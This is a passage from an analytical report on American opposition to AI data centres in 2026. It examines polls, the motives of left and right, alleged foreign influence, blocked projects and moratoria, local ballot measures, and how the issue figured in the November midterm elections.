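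The often-cited finding that only 8% of opponents live near a data centre is less convincing evidence that the dislike has gone national, though Fortune (2026) took it as a sign of this. Most Americans don't live near a data centre, so the figure for supporters might be just as low. People can also object on purely local grounds to a data centre that hasn't been built yet.

We can learn more about motives from interviews. Jasmine Sun, a writer from San Francisco, interviewed activists, workers, planners and politicians in Wisconsin and Michigan. In *No data centers in my backyard*, she reports that residents gave the same answer to promises about closed-loop cooling, millions in taxes and a thousand jobs: "I don't believe them." Some were speaking from experience. Michigan's utilities had repeatedly raised rates before saying that rates would not rise, and in Wisconsin the electronics company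 Foxconn had promised a vast factory but built only a fraction of it.

Bigger offers sometimes made people more suspicious, because they looked like bribes. Sun explains this with the Greek word *thymos*, the desire for others to recognise one's worth. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama uses the term to explain why people care about more than their material interests. A secret deal denies residents that recognition even if it would leave them better off. For example, Christine LeJeune, an opponent in Wisconsin, told The New Republic that her mayor claimed to be learning about a project at the same time as residents, but public records showed he had already been in contact with the developer.

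Sun and Brookings disagree about what data centres represent to their opponents. Brookings thinks the anger is about AI, but Sun heard little about specific harms from AI and concludes that "AI populism" is "more about populism than about AI". The Annenberg surveys fit Sun's view better, since opposition to data centres rose by 12 points while opinions of AI hardly moved. However, people who already disliked AI may have started opposing data centres as a way to act on that dislike.

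If opponents mainly want to limit the power of Big Tech, data centres may be the wrong target, because a company that loses a zoning vote still has its models, its lobbyists and nearly all of its money. In *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, Schneier and Sanders accept that communities have legitimate complaints but worry that the focus on buildings obscures AI companies' political and financial influence.

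### What each camp thinks is wrong

The left usually attributes the quarrel to corporate power. The American Prospect (2026) argued in April that technology billionaires use their wealth to gain political power that undermines democratic government. There is good evidence that they spend heavily. According to Brookings, the super PAC Leading the Future began with $140 million, reportedly including $50 million each from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. A modest person with the same power would pose the same problem for democracy, so the Prospect's complaint that the billionaires are narcissists is beside the point.

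The left's account is also about consent. Astra Taylor, a left-wing writer, argued in an interview with The New Republic that people are frustrated partly because developers build data centres in their communities without their knowledge or agreement.

The populist right starts from local self-rule. HumansFirst's complaint in July was about liberty, and Florida's Governor DeSantis objected when Trump tried to stop states from regulating AI. DeSantis called the attempt "bad policy and even worse politics" (Battelle, 2026, *The Data Center Debate Rages. Will It Change the Course of History?*). Populists on the right see the villains as an elite in Washington and Silicon Valley who look down on ordinary Americans. Some call these people "globalists", meaning that they are loyal to international business instead of the nation. The word also has a history in antisemitic conspiracy theories, so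 listeners can understand the same speech quite differently.

The New American, the John Birch Society's magazine, is also suspicious of the race with China, which it describes as a story the government tells whenever people resist. It points out that the United States already has far more data centres than any other country, and hints at "more sinister implications". But much of its argument is ordinary. It says that farmers in the West have fought over water for decades and would object to data centres whatever China did.

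Further right, some opponents see data centres as part of a plot. Guillaud (2026), in *De l'opposition d'extrême-droite aux data centers en Amérique*, summarises Molly Taft's reporting on them for *WIRED*. Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, has described hyperscale companies on his *War Room* programme as weapons laboratories aimed at the population. Joe Allen, a regular on the programme, wrote a book presenting transhumanism (the belief that people should use technology to exceed their biological limits) as a war against humanity. His slogan "Humans First" became the name of the organisation that later called the July protests.

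These theories often start from something true. Battelle cites back-room deals, shell companies buying land, bunker-like buildings full of humming machines, and executives predicting that AI will surpass humanity. Officials in Tucson concealed a company's name for years. Nobody has produced evidence that the companies intend to harm the public, but secrecy makes that claim harder to dismiss.

HumansFirst has itself become the subject of such a theory. The conservative writer Jordan Schachtel claimed that people close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good, had created the group as a Trojan horse to make AI safety acceptable to conservatives. Allen angrily rejected the claim but accepted that it raised questions about hidden influence.

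Taft found that Marjorie Taylor Greene and Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, were among the first politicians to worry about data centre projects. Guillaud wonders whether the far right is trying to take over a cause that the left made popular, and that may be true of some on the right who joined later.

### Where they agree, and where they only use the same words

Left and right agree most about concentrated power. In statements quoted by Brookings, Senator Hawley warned that a few companies are assembling "capital, information, and political power without precedent in the American experience", and Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, said that they have "too much power over our economy, our society, and our democracy".

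Agreement about a particular place can also change what people care about. The Verge found committed Trump voters worrying about contaminated groundwater and "forever chemicals", long-lasting industrial pollutants that environmentalists have campaigned against for years. These voters had not necessarily changed their minds about other issues.

The two sides agree less about "surveillance". When Greene attacked the "surveillance state", her examples included cameras that read number plates. Armas objects that technology companies help Immigration and Customs Enforcement deport her neighbours, which many Trump voters want the agency to do. Those voters might object to the same software only if they thought the government would use it on them.

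The left and right also mean different things by "elite". The left considers a technology billionaire elite because of his money, and thinks worse of him if he donates to Trump. Chuck Gray, a Wyoming Republican, called the technology industry a "liberal empire".

The best way to tell whether both sides believe in local control is to see whether they still support it when it blocks a project they like. Michigan townships used their zoning powers against wind and solar farms that the Democratic governor wanted. Environmentalists generally saw this as an obstacle, but many now praise local control when the project is a data centre. The Talking Points Memo reader thought local government was almost the only place left where ordinary people could successfully resist technology companies, but the same powers also let them resist clean energy.

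### What would tell the explanations apart?

The two explanations predict different survey results.

| Question | If local costs matter most | If Big Tech and the system matter most |
|---|---|---|
| What happens when someone offers to cover the costs? | Opposition falls sharply | People doubt the offer or refuse it |
| How do data centres compare with other large projects? | About as unpopular as projects with similar effects | Much less popular than their effects would suggest |
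| Does distrust of institutions predict opposition? | Hardly, among people who expect the same costs | Yes, even among people who expect the same costs |

**Covering the costs.** Promises to protect bills, repay communities or use cleaner power all raise support in polls, as the local explanation predicts. The amount people want in return for their support also partly resembles compensation for an ordinary nuisance, since richer people usually demand more to put up with noise or a spoiled view. In the National Security Institute's survey, the typical sceptic with a household income under $75,000 wanted $10,000, while one with an income above $150,000 wanted $50,000. But the 22% who wanted more than $1 million probably meant to refuse.

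More voters support the companies' promises than trust them to act voluntarily. When the Rainey Center described the White House pledge under which technology companies would supply their own power, 56% of voters supported it and 14% opposed it. Yet 61% wanted Congress to make it law, and only 15% thought a voluntary commitment was enough. Promises may also achieve less once a local dispute has begun. Climate Power (2026) found that voters in rural counties with contentious data centres remained less supportive than other voters even of data centres with clean power, though a majority still accepted them.

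The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* reports a poll in which 57% of likely voters would keep out a data centre with no rules specific to AI, and 38% would keep out one with "safety guardrails". Such guardrails would not lower anybody's bills, so the difference suggests that some of the opposition is to AI itself. But the institute campaigns on the dangers of AI, "guardrails" is a vague, reassuring word, and some respondents may have thought it meant protection for their water. The institute also overstates the result by describing "majority support" for the version with guardrails, which 47% would allow.

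The Harvard survey found nothing very unusual about data centres in November 2025. Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026) reports that by August 2026 they were the least popular of ten possible local developments, behind power plants, office complexes and shopping malls, with 26% in favour and 46% against. The surveys used different questions about different projects, so the decline may be smaller than it looks. Still, both results could be accurate for their time, since most people may have seen data centres as just another industrial project until they became well known.

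The August survey also gives some of the best evidence that AI matters to the opposition. Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026) reports that people who think AI is bad for society are considerably more opposed to data centres. They are also more negative about other developments, but the gap is far wider for data centres. The same presentation identifies resource use as the public's top worry, so dislike of AI hasn't replaced concern about water and power. The National Security Institute's experiment also found that people were judging the AI industry.

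International comparisons support the same conclusion, though less firmly. WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* reports that Public First found lower support for data centres in the United States than in any of the other 14 countries it surveyed. Nuisances such as cooling-fan noise are the same in every country, so something about American politics may explain the difference. But the United States is also building many more data centres, and larger ones, which could explain it too.

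Polls differ on how much mentioning AI changes support for data centres. Change Research found only a small effect, but FXBG Advance's *AI Affects People's Feelings about Data Centers* reports that when the data centre was for AI, support fell from 45% to 26% among people aged 35 to 49 and from 27% to 10% among those over 65.

**Measuring distrust.** Researchers have done the least work on this question. Third Way found that people don't trust technology companies or government to protect their interests, and Sun heard the same in person. But most Americans distrust both, including many who would accept a data centre. A proper test would ask the same people about their trust, the costs they expect and their support for data centres, preferably before anyone proposed one nearby. The Annenberg Public Policy Center did a similar study of AI use, and found that how much people used AI in the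 spring did not predict whether they opposed data centres in the summer.

Opinion may be so lopsided simply because supporters of data centres haven't made their case. Charles Franklin, who runs the Marquette Law School poll in Wisconsin, told Sun that public feeling becomes this skewed only when one side fails to do so. Josh Marshall, the editor of Talking Points Memo, compared data centres with the reservoirs that flooded farming towns north of New York City in the 19th century. Millions of New Yorkers wanted the water, but hardly any city is demanding a data centre in the same way.

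Reddit discussions suggest that the two explanations work together. Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026), in *The Infrastructure Divide*, collected 798 posts and 102,328 comments from the site and used an AI model to classify the posts as for, against or neutral. Among the arguments against data centres, 43% concerned resource use, 34% secrecy and disputed approvals, and only 21% political opposition or holding politicians and companies to account. But posts with an emotional or provocative political angle attracted the most engagement, while discussion of water and power was scattered across less popular threads.

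The study probably overstates opposition, because it counted posts reporting the rejection of a data centre as posts against data centres. Reddit's users also aren't typical Americans. These problems have less effect on the contrast between what people argue about and what spreads. That contrast may help explain how a complaint about one town's wells becomes part of a national argument about oligarchs.

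### Is the anger based on misinformation?

Some supporters of data centres think both explanations give opponents too much credit. The Washington Examiner's *Panic! At the Data Center* blames the opposition on "misinformation and social panic". Its main example is Loudoun County, one of the richest counties in America. Another Examiner article cited a Heatmap poll in which people were more likely to support a coal power plant near them than an AI data centre, which the article described as "literally just a warehouse full of computers".

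Many people do have the facts wrong. A coal plant normally does much more harm to its neighbours' lungs than a data centre does, and some claims greatly overstated Project Jupiter's water use. Researchers at Caltech thought that misleading early reporting may have exaggerated fears about water, but that the public was right to worry about electricity.

But Loudoun is a poor guide to what a rural county should expect, since most of its data centres are much smaller than a new AI campus. The investor Kevin O'Leary's Stratos project in Utah was originally going to be about twice the size of Manhattan. Ben Abbott, an environmental scientist at Brigham Young University, told New Lines Magazine that he had long urged people to calm down about data centres. Utah already had 35 of them without a comparable revolt.

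Mistakes also spread more easily when companies and officials withhold the correct figures. *Why Silicon Valley's Data Center Message Is All Wrong*, in the conservative Daily Wire, argues that people project fears about unemployment and social control onto "a windowless building down the road". But it also puts much of the blame on the industry's secrecy, which it says made the public assume that the outcome was fixed. Sun returned to San Francisco "slightly ashamed" of having believed caricatures of the opponents.

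### Is someone paying for it?

A more serious charge is that foreign governments or billionaires manufactured the opposition. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said in May that the opposition was "not organic and local" and that some of it was "foreign-sourced dark money". In June, *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (Axios, 2026) reported that groups supporting the AI industry believed they were tracking a wave of messages from Chinese-linked bots. Republican leaders of a House committee asked the FBI and the White House what they knew, and Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas asked the Justice Department to investigate.

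There is evidence of a small Chinese effort to influence the debate. OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to make posts and images about data centres and electricity prices. A private Chinese firm working for provincial governments probably ran them. The Heritage Foundation's *Is China Working Against U.S. Data Centers?* adds that Chinese actors passed off comic strips about greedy data centre owners as the work of a Maryland news outlet. Heritage, a conservative think tank, wants state and national governments to do more about such operations.

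But the posts reached few people. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations, said that the operation had tried to interfere in a debate that "existed already", and that he saw no sign of success, according to Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026). Nimmo's conclusion is more credible because OpenAI would benefit from blaming China. Graphika, a company that analyses social media, tracked the subject for a year and found that Americans led the conversation. The exceptions included Facebook pages with administrators in Bangladesh, which may have posted AI-generated pictures of data centres just to earn money.

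O'Leary made the most specific accusation, saying his team had found two "cells" in Utah working for the Chinese government against Stratos: a nonprofit called Alliance for a Better Utah and a consultancy called Elevate Strategies. Both denied it, and the nonprofit made a fundraising video about the accusation, decorated with a hammer and sickle. O'Leary also claimed that millions of dollars were arriving from China. That is hard to reconcile with the nonprofit's tax documents, which showed revenue of around $200,000 in 2024, about the same as in every year of the past decade.

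Claims about money from wealthy foreigners are harder to dismiss altogether. The news service The Center Square reported that the American Energy Institute, which campaigns for American energy production, put funding from foreign billionaires at more than $39 million. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, accepts that a billionaire aligned with the Chinese Communist Party funds fringe left-wing groups in America, which have begun to pay more attention to data centres and helped to block them in one or two places. But one or two places can't account for a national change in opinion. And if $39 million could change national opinion, the industry's much larger spending should have reversed some of that change.

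Many people on the right also rejected the foreign-plot theory. Reader Supported News' *Amid Data Center Protests, a Billionaire and the Trump Administration* reported criticism of it from technology insiders, opponents of China, conservatives close to the White House, and Trump voters who were protesting against data centres. The Ford School's *Green* (2026) reported that Ben Green, who studies technology and society at the University of Michigan, suggested that doubters attend a town hall. They would see there that the anger is real, but not where people got their information. Almost everywhere Sun went, residents on each side thought that somebody was paying the other.

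## What has the opposition stopped, and did it sway elections?

Opponents have stopped or slowed dozens of data centres, but the largest companies still planned to spend far more in 2026 than they had in 2025. On 3 November voters chose tighter limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Democrats who had campaigned against data centres won important races the same day, though there is little evidence that the issue decided many votes outside local contests.

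### Counting blocked projects

The best-known count comes from Data Center Watch, a research firm that tracks local opposition and sells the project-level data behind its totals. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, between January and March 2026. The firm called this a quarterly record and said it roughly matched the whole of 2025. That is a loose match, since The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects* (2026) gives the firm's 2025 total as $156 billion, but the new figure was still more than three times that year's quarterly average.

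The firm's public summary combines blocked and delayed projects in one total and doesn't define "delayed", which could mean that a board postponed a vote by a month or that a lawsuit held up construction for years. The firm separated the two in its first report, published in 2025, and delayed projects made up $46 billion of the $64 billion it counted. If the proportions were the same in early 2026, opponents blocked only about $37 billion of projects.

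A blocked project may still go ahead later. Saline Township reversed its refusal within about a month, and Project Blue went ahead outside Tucson's city limits. The dollar figures also depend heavily on a few very large proposals. Project Jupiter has an advertised cost of $165 billion, more than all 75 projects combined.

The count probably also leaves out some of the opposition's successes. A developer who hears about an angry meeting in the next county may drop a site before announcing anything, and nobody would record that as a blocked project.

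Opponents were better organised than before. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of active groups grew from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later, and Data Center Watch found them in 49 states. The count ends in March, before most of the events that made data centres a national issue.

### Compared with what companies are building

The $130 billion is the full cost of 75 projects that would take years to build. If they took four years, losing all of them would reduce spending by about $33 billion a year. That is less than 5% of the more than $700 billion that five companies expected to put into American data centres in 2026, according to PBS News.

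If every quarter were like the first, opponents would disrupt $520 billion worth of projects a year. The industry would eventually run short of places to build, unless most of those projects moved elsewhere or went ahead later.

The companies' spending plans showed no sign of a shortage. In October, the four largest spenders forecast a combined total of at least $720 billion for 2026, about three-quarters more than in 2025. These figures cover spending worldwide, so they could mask a small effect on American data centres, but not a collapse.

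Many data centres would have been late even without protests, often because they were waiting for a grid connection. When a project faces both local opposition and a wait for power, it is hard to tell which delayed it.

### Pauses by states and towns

A moratorium can affect more projects than a refusal because it covers every project in an area, including those not yet proposed. State lawmakers filed more than 300 bills about data centres in the first six weeks of 2026, and Data Center Watch found that politicians from both parties had proposed statewide moratoria in 14 states.

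Maine's legislature passed a pause on data centres, but the Democratic governor, Janet Mills, vetoed it. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, reported that communities around the country then turned to local ballot measures. Maine may still adopt a pause, because its next governor, Hannah Pingree, has called for one.

The governors of New York and Texas acted themselves, using state control over permits and grid connections. New York's pause in July applied to state environmental permits for large data centres. The pause holds up developers who still need a permit, but has much less effect on those who already have one. The Texas order in August concerned projects waiting to join the grid, so it may not hold up a data centre that generates all its own electricity.

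Local governments have adopted more than 300 bans and pauses. Some are in conservative places, such as Hill County, Texas, and Cass County, Nebraska, where the pause lasts 12 months. Others are shorter, including a 180-day moratorium that voters in Maine approved in November. A pause can give officials time to write rules on noise, water or distance from homes. If they don't write any, the developer can come back when the pause ends.

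Investors took the threat seriously after the elections. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, quoted a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity. Technology shares fell sharply that week on fears of slower construction, according to Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*. However, "affect" could mean many things, and a short pause does little harm to a site that is still waiting for electricity.

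### Will the bans survive in court?

Temporary halts are usually easier to defend in court than permanent bans. In 2002 the US Supreme Court ruled that two building moratoria around Lake Tahoe, which had lasted 32 months in total, did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. Federal law therefore gives fairly strong protection to a town that pauses data centres for a year while it rewrites its zoning rules. State law may offer less. Texas, for example, gives its counties very little power over land use, so a county moratorium there is easier to challenge than one in a city with zoning powers.

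Developers have several arguments against a permanent ban:

- **Exclusionary zoning.** The developer used this argument against Saline Township. Pennsylvania's courts are especially receptive to it, because they generally expect local zoning to allow every lawful use somewhere.
- **Earlier approval.** A developer who already has permits, or has started building, can often finish under the old rules. A ban therefore tends to protect a town from the next data centre more than from the one that made residents angry.
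- **State law.** A state can often overrule its towns. In 2015 Ohio's Supreme Court decided that the city of Munroe Falls couldn't use its own rules to stop an oil and gas well that the state had approved. If Ohio passed a similar law for data centres, the bans that its towns adopted in November could be in trouble.

Small towns may give in before a judge rules on any of this, because they can't afford the lawyers.

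Opponents also go to court, usually to argue that officials skipped a required step such as public notice. These cases can delay a project, but the remedy is often for officials to complete the step. The halt to Project Jupiter's well, for example, lasted less than four weeks.

### Voters get a direct say

Ballot measures let residents set the rules themselves. Earlier in 2026, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, decided to require voter approval for certain future tax incentives. *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (Krawczyk, 2026) describes the vote as a response to unwanted construction, so it came too late to prevent the data centre that had prompted it. By 11 August, voters had decided four local measures and chosen the tighter limits each time (Ballotpedia, 2026).

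Opponents in Ohio wanted to go much further and proposed an amendment to the state constitution to ban new data centres with a peak demand above 25 megawatts, about a fortieth of what the computers at Amazon's New Carlisle campus can draw. They needed 413,487 valid signatures by 1 July, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Data Center Fight Heads Toward Ballot* (2026). They evidently didn't get them in time, since all the data centre measures on November's ballots were local.

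Ohio had 21 of the 41 data centre measures that voters decided on 3 November. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres above 25 megawatts, a limit that would allow an ordinary data centre but not a large AI campus. Granville, Hubbard, Piqua, Upper Sandusky and Urbana banned them altogether. Voters in Perry instead set financial and operating conditions for hyperscale companies that want tax breaks, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026).

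The other measures varied even more:

| Place | What voters decided |
|---|---|
| Illinois, seven measures | Backed moratoria or restrictions, or voted against advisory questions in favour of data centres |
| Edgewater, Florida | Put a ban in the city's charter |
| A community in Nevada | Refused to allow data centres in the Eldorado Valley Transfer Area |
| A community in Wisconsin | Required a public vote on any development costing more than $450 million |
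| A community in New Jersey | Voted against an advisory question in favour of data centres |
| Emporia, Kansas | Prohibited some large battery storage systems |
| Harwood, North Dakota | Rejected extra reviews for industrial projects, including data centres |

Opponents lost only in Harwood, according to Ballotpedia's final count. Earlier reports differed slightly. For example, Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) counted two defeats, and *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) found measures in 13 states, while Trapnell found them in 10.

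Some of the 40 victories were in advisory votes, and the one in Emporia was about batteries, so not all of them produced bans. Opponents tend to organise measures in places where they expect to win, so the results don't show that 98% of American towns would vote the same way. The margins are more informative. Several of the Ohio measures passed with more than 70% of the vote, close to the 71% of Americans who told Gallup in March that they opposed a local AI data centre, so people who express opposition in polls seem to vote that way too.

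Many Republicans must have supported these bans. Urbana, where the ban received more than 70% of the vote, is in strongly Republican Champaign County. If Republicans made up 60% of the voters there, at least half of them would have had to vote for the ban, even if everyone else supported it.

Ohio also had a joint organisation, which was missing at the firehouse in Murdock. Ruddock describes Conserve Ohio as a bipartisan grassroots movement and reports that it supported charter amendments in ten cities and villages, all of which passed. "I mean, these were not just barely wins," said Jessica Baker, one of its founders. *How Data Center Opponents Won the Election* (Gearino, 2026) called the state the epicentre of the movement. Ohio is one of the clearest cases of left and right working together and getting what they wanted, probably because the question was narrow and neither party's name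 was on it.

### Removing the officials

Voters can also punish officials who approve data centres. In April 2026, after the city council in Festus, Missouri, approved a $6 billion project, voters removed all four members who were up for re-election, half of the council. Voters in Warrenton, Virginia, did something similar in 2024.

Opponents who don't want to wait for the next election can collect signatures to force a recall vote before an official's term ends. Some Michigan residents already knew how to organise a recall from their disputes over wind and solar farms. But replacing officials, whether by recall or regular election, doesn't reliably stop a particular data centre, because the new council usually inherits the contracts that the old one signed, and breaking them can mean paying damages. The threat of removal probably has more effect on officials in neighbouring towns who haven't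 yet voted on a project.

### The results on 3 November

Democrats won both houses of Congress by margins that surprised nearly everyone. By 6 November they had 54 seats in the Senate and 259 in the House, their biggest congressional landslide in half a century, according to Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*. Data centres were an issue in several of the most important races:

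| Race | Result | Part played by data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Texas governor | Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat, beat Greg Abbott | Hinojosa called for a moratorium; Abbott ordered a pause in August |
| Texas senator | James Talarico, a Democrat, won | Talarico wanted to end a sales tax exemption worth a projected $3.3 billion |
| Ohio governor | Democrats took the office from Republicans | The winner's platform took a hard line on data centres |
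| Ohio senator | Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, beat Jon Husted | Brown called Husted "the face of data centers" |
| Georgia governor | Keisha Lance Bottoms, a Democrat, won | Bottoms wanted to pause construction |
| Georgia utility commission | Democrats gained a third seat out of five | The main issue was electricity bills |
| South Carolina senator | Annie Andrews, a Democrat, beat Darline Graham | Advertisements called the senator "Data Center Darline" |
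| Michigan senator | Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat, won | El-Sayed supported a local moratorium in Ypsilanti Township |
| New Jersey's 2nd district | Democrats won Jeff Van Drew's seat | A large data centre was under construction in Vineland |

PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) noted that Texas, Ohio and Georgia are centres of the industry and that Republicans had long held their governorships.

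Georgia's utility commission is the most convincing case of the opposition swaying an election. The commission regulates electricity rates, so voters' choices affect their electricity bills unusually directly. Democrats had already won two seats in 2025 with much the same argument, and the third gave them control for the first time since 1996.

The evidence from Texas is more ambiguous. If voters were choosing mainly on candidates' positions on data centres, Abbott should have gained some support by pausing grid approvals and promising to end the industry's tax break. Either voters thought he had changed his mind too late, or they had other reasons to want a new governor. Matthew Rodriguez, an organiser in El Paso, told Ruddock that rural people resented officials who closed their schools while "giving billions to data centers". His account suggests the two explanations are hard to separate,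 because opposition to data centres can stem partly from anger over school closures.

Data centres were a prominent issue in Ohio, which has more than 200 of them. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of people wanted a temporary ban on new ones. Democrats won the governorship for the first time since 2006. In the Senate race, Brown accused Husted of giving away $2.5 billion to out-of-state companies. Husted had sponsored a bill to stop households paying for grid upgrades that data centres need, but it failed to pass.

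### New Jersey's 2nd district

Aronoff argues that the opposition affected elections, citing a district that few people expected Democrats to win. The district covers much of southern New Jersey, including Atlantic City, Cape May and Vineland, a city of 62,000 where a company called DataOne was building an AI data centre.

DataOne's chief executive, Charles-Antoine Beyney, told the New Jersey Globe that the Vineland data centre was originally planned to draw 50 megawatts from the grid. It grew to more than 300 megawatts, with its own gas-fired power. Beyney told a town hall in January that the company would pay its own utility bills and use various technologies to reach "net-zero" energy consumption. Van Drew, a Republican in his fourth term, said that data centres needed scrutiny and regulation but that he had received reassurances about Vineland. *The AI data center boom*, a news article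 from Winder for Congress, reports that Bayly Winder, one of the Democrats who wanted Van Drew's seat, drove around the district with a nearly life-size cardboard Van Drew and pretended to debate it.

The data centre gave local Democrats a good campaign issue, but it is less clear that it won them the seat. Vineland makes up roughly 8% of the district's population of about 775,000. If anger about the data centre had moved the result in Vineland by ten points, a very large effect for one issue, the district-wide result would have moved by only 0.8 points, assuming average turnout. To have had a larger effect, data centres must also have changed votes in places such as Cape May, where people were more likely to be thinking about their electricity bills than about the building itself.

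### Who paid for the campaign

*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that super PACs focused on AI spent $72.3 million on the elections. Groups that campaign for AI safety or against the power of technology companies spent $44.4 million of this, while the industry's supporters spent $27.9 million. The totals exclude groups that aren't super PACs, such as Build American AI, the nonprofit that was promoting data centres in Ohio.

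The industry gained little from its spending. Hashim noted that Leading the Future, its main super PAC, lost in South Carolina, the only competitive race it had entered. Graham lost there despite receiving $4.5 million from AI donors. By contrast, two anti-industry groups tried to defeat 11 candidates, all of whom lost. But when a group targets vulnerable candidates from the losing party in a landslide, most of them will lose however much it spends.

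Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertisements against data centres, nearly twice what all the AI super PACs spent, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Semafor found that Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against data centres or technology companies.

Newsweek also rated members of Congress from AI sceptic to AI booster, and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans (87%) who had lost by the next morning were boosters. But it doesn't give the share of boosters among the Republicans who won. If that share was also close to 87%, supporting AI made no difference. For the Senate, Newsweek says that two of the five defeated Republicans, "or 60 percent", were boosters, but two out of five is 40%.

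### Did data centres decide votes?

Hashim wrote in the AI newsletter *Transformer* that AI doesn't seem to have decided people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. Two days later, he and his colleagues added that AI was probably connected to issues that did, including the economy, corruption and the feeling that government serves the wealthy.

Some evidence suggests a larger effect. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported a similar result, and found that most people who opposed a local data centre voted for Democrats. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reported that a Hart Research poll for Climate Power found a 21-point Democratic advantage on the issue among voters in battleground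 areas. Survey researchers from the University of Massachusetts argue in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) that the Democratic victory and the rejection of data centres are related.

None of this shows that anybody changed sides. In the Massachusetts researchers' August survey, 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans opposed a local data centre. If equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans voted, and all of them chose their usual party, Democrats would still win 59% of opponents' votes because more Democrats oppose data centres. The finding that most opponents voted Democratic is therefore what we would expect if the issue had no effect.

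CBS also found that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area, and that most of those opponents voted for Republicans anyway. In an NBC poll a month before the election, only 3% of voters called AI data centres the most important issue facing the country. Those voters could still matter in a close race, but many of them were probably Democrats already.

Reason, a libertarian magazine that supports data centres, nevertheless concluded that this had been a data centre election. It argued that 3% was a lot for an issue that hardly existed in 2024, and that voters who named the cost of living may have been thinking about their electricity bills. The second argument is reasonable but hard to test, because groceries, housing and fuel had also become more expensive.

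Reason also discussed a result that didn't fit its own argument: Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't. The magazine explained that Republicans had turned against data centres too, so the issue no longer distinguished the candidates. Consistent with this, Axios found in August that candidates in both parties were backing away from projects. Or Democrats may have run these advertisements mostly in difficult districts, where they would have done worse with any message. Either way, the pattern doesn't support the idea that data centres won seats.

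Garofalo (2026), in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*, lists other reasons for the Democratic victory: high prices, the war in Iran and its effect on petrol, and the usual swing against the president's party. He works for the American Economic Liberties Project, which has an interest in crediting the revolt, but he accepts that no single factor decides an election. Democrats also gained seats almost everywhere, which is easier to explain by a national mood than by data centres that most voters have never seen. Hashim's judgement fits the evidence better than Reason's, although an effect of a point or two in some states would be compatible with both.

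### What would show an effect

Exit polls can't settle whether the opposition swayed elections, because they rely on voters' own explanations after they have voted. Four other kinds of data would be more useful.

Researchers could compare how vote shares changed between 2022 and 2026 in precincts near proposed data centres and in similar precincts elsewhere. If the Democratic share rose by nine points near the sites and by six elsewhere, the extra three points would be a reasonable estimate of the local effect. In New Jersey, they could check whether the vote share of Van Drew's party fell more in Vineland than in similar towns farther away. This method would miss any effect that reached the whole state through electricity bills.

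The 21 Ohio measures are especially valuable because people voted on data centres and candidates on the same ballot. Some election offices release anonymous records of individual ballots. These would show how many people supported a ban and still voted for Husted, but not how they had voted in earlier elections.

Surveying the same people in the spring and again in November could show whether Republicans who disliked data centres were more likely to switch their votes than those who didn't. Researchers would need to compare people with similar views of Trump and the economy, since those views could explain both the dislike and the switch.

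A campaign can test advertisements by showing one about data centres in some randomly chosen areas and one about grocery prices in others, then comparing the results. Democratic and Republican operatives told the *New York Post* just before the election that messages against data centres were performing poorly. They may have had evidence from such tests, but campaigns seldom publish them.

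## Do left and right want the same thing, and can the alliance last?

Left and right want several of the same protections, especially for electricity bills and a community's right to refuse a data centre. They disagree about whether to stop construction everywhere and what a halt would be for. Two weeks after the November elections, a group of House Democrats gathered to demand a nationwide moratorium, and a senior Republican firmly opposed one. Alliances in a single town or county therefore have a better chance of lasting than a national one.

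### The demands compared

The most ambitious proposal is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. In March, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders' office, called it a "reasonable pause", but it has no end date. The Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would bar anyone from starting, continuing or upgrading an AI data centre until Congress passed one or more laws that met a list of conditions and explicitly ended the moratorium. Work would stop even on half-finished sites such as Project Jupiter.

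The new law or laws would have to make companies get federal approval before releasing AI products, prevent AI from displacing workers, and share the companies' wealth with the public. Any later data centre could not raise consumers' bills, harm the environment or take subsidies, and would have to create union jobs and have the consent of the communities it affects. To stop companies from moving abroad, the bill would also ban exports of AI chips to any country without comparable laws, which at present probably means every country.

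Florida's law, which Governor Ron DeSantis signed in May, regulates large data centres but doesn't halt them. Carlton Fields' *Florida Senate Bill 484*, a law firm's summary, says that cities and counties keep their existing planning powers over customers whose electricity demand peaks at 50 megawatts or more. The state's utility regulator must make each of these customers pay its full cost of service. Officials must refuse a large data centre a water permit if its water use would harm local water resources. A Florida Senate summary adds that utilities must remain free to cut off large customers in an emergency, and that a company can't avoid the rules by splitting one site into several smaller accounts.

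| Demand | Sanders's bill | Florida's law | Could left and right both support it? |
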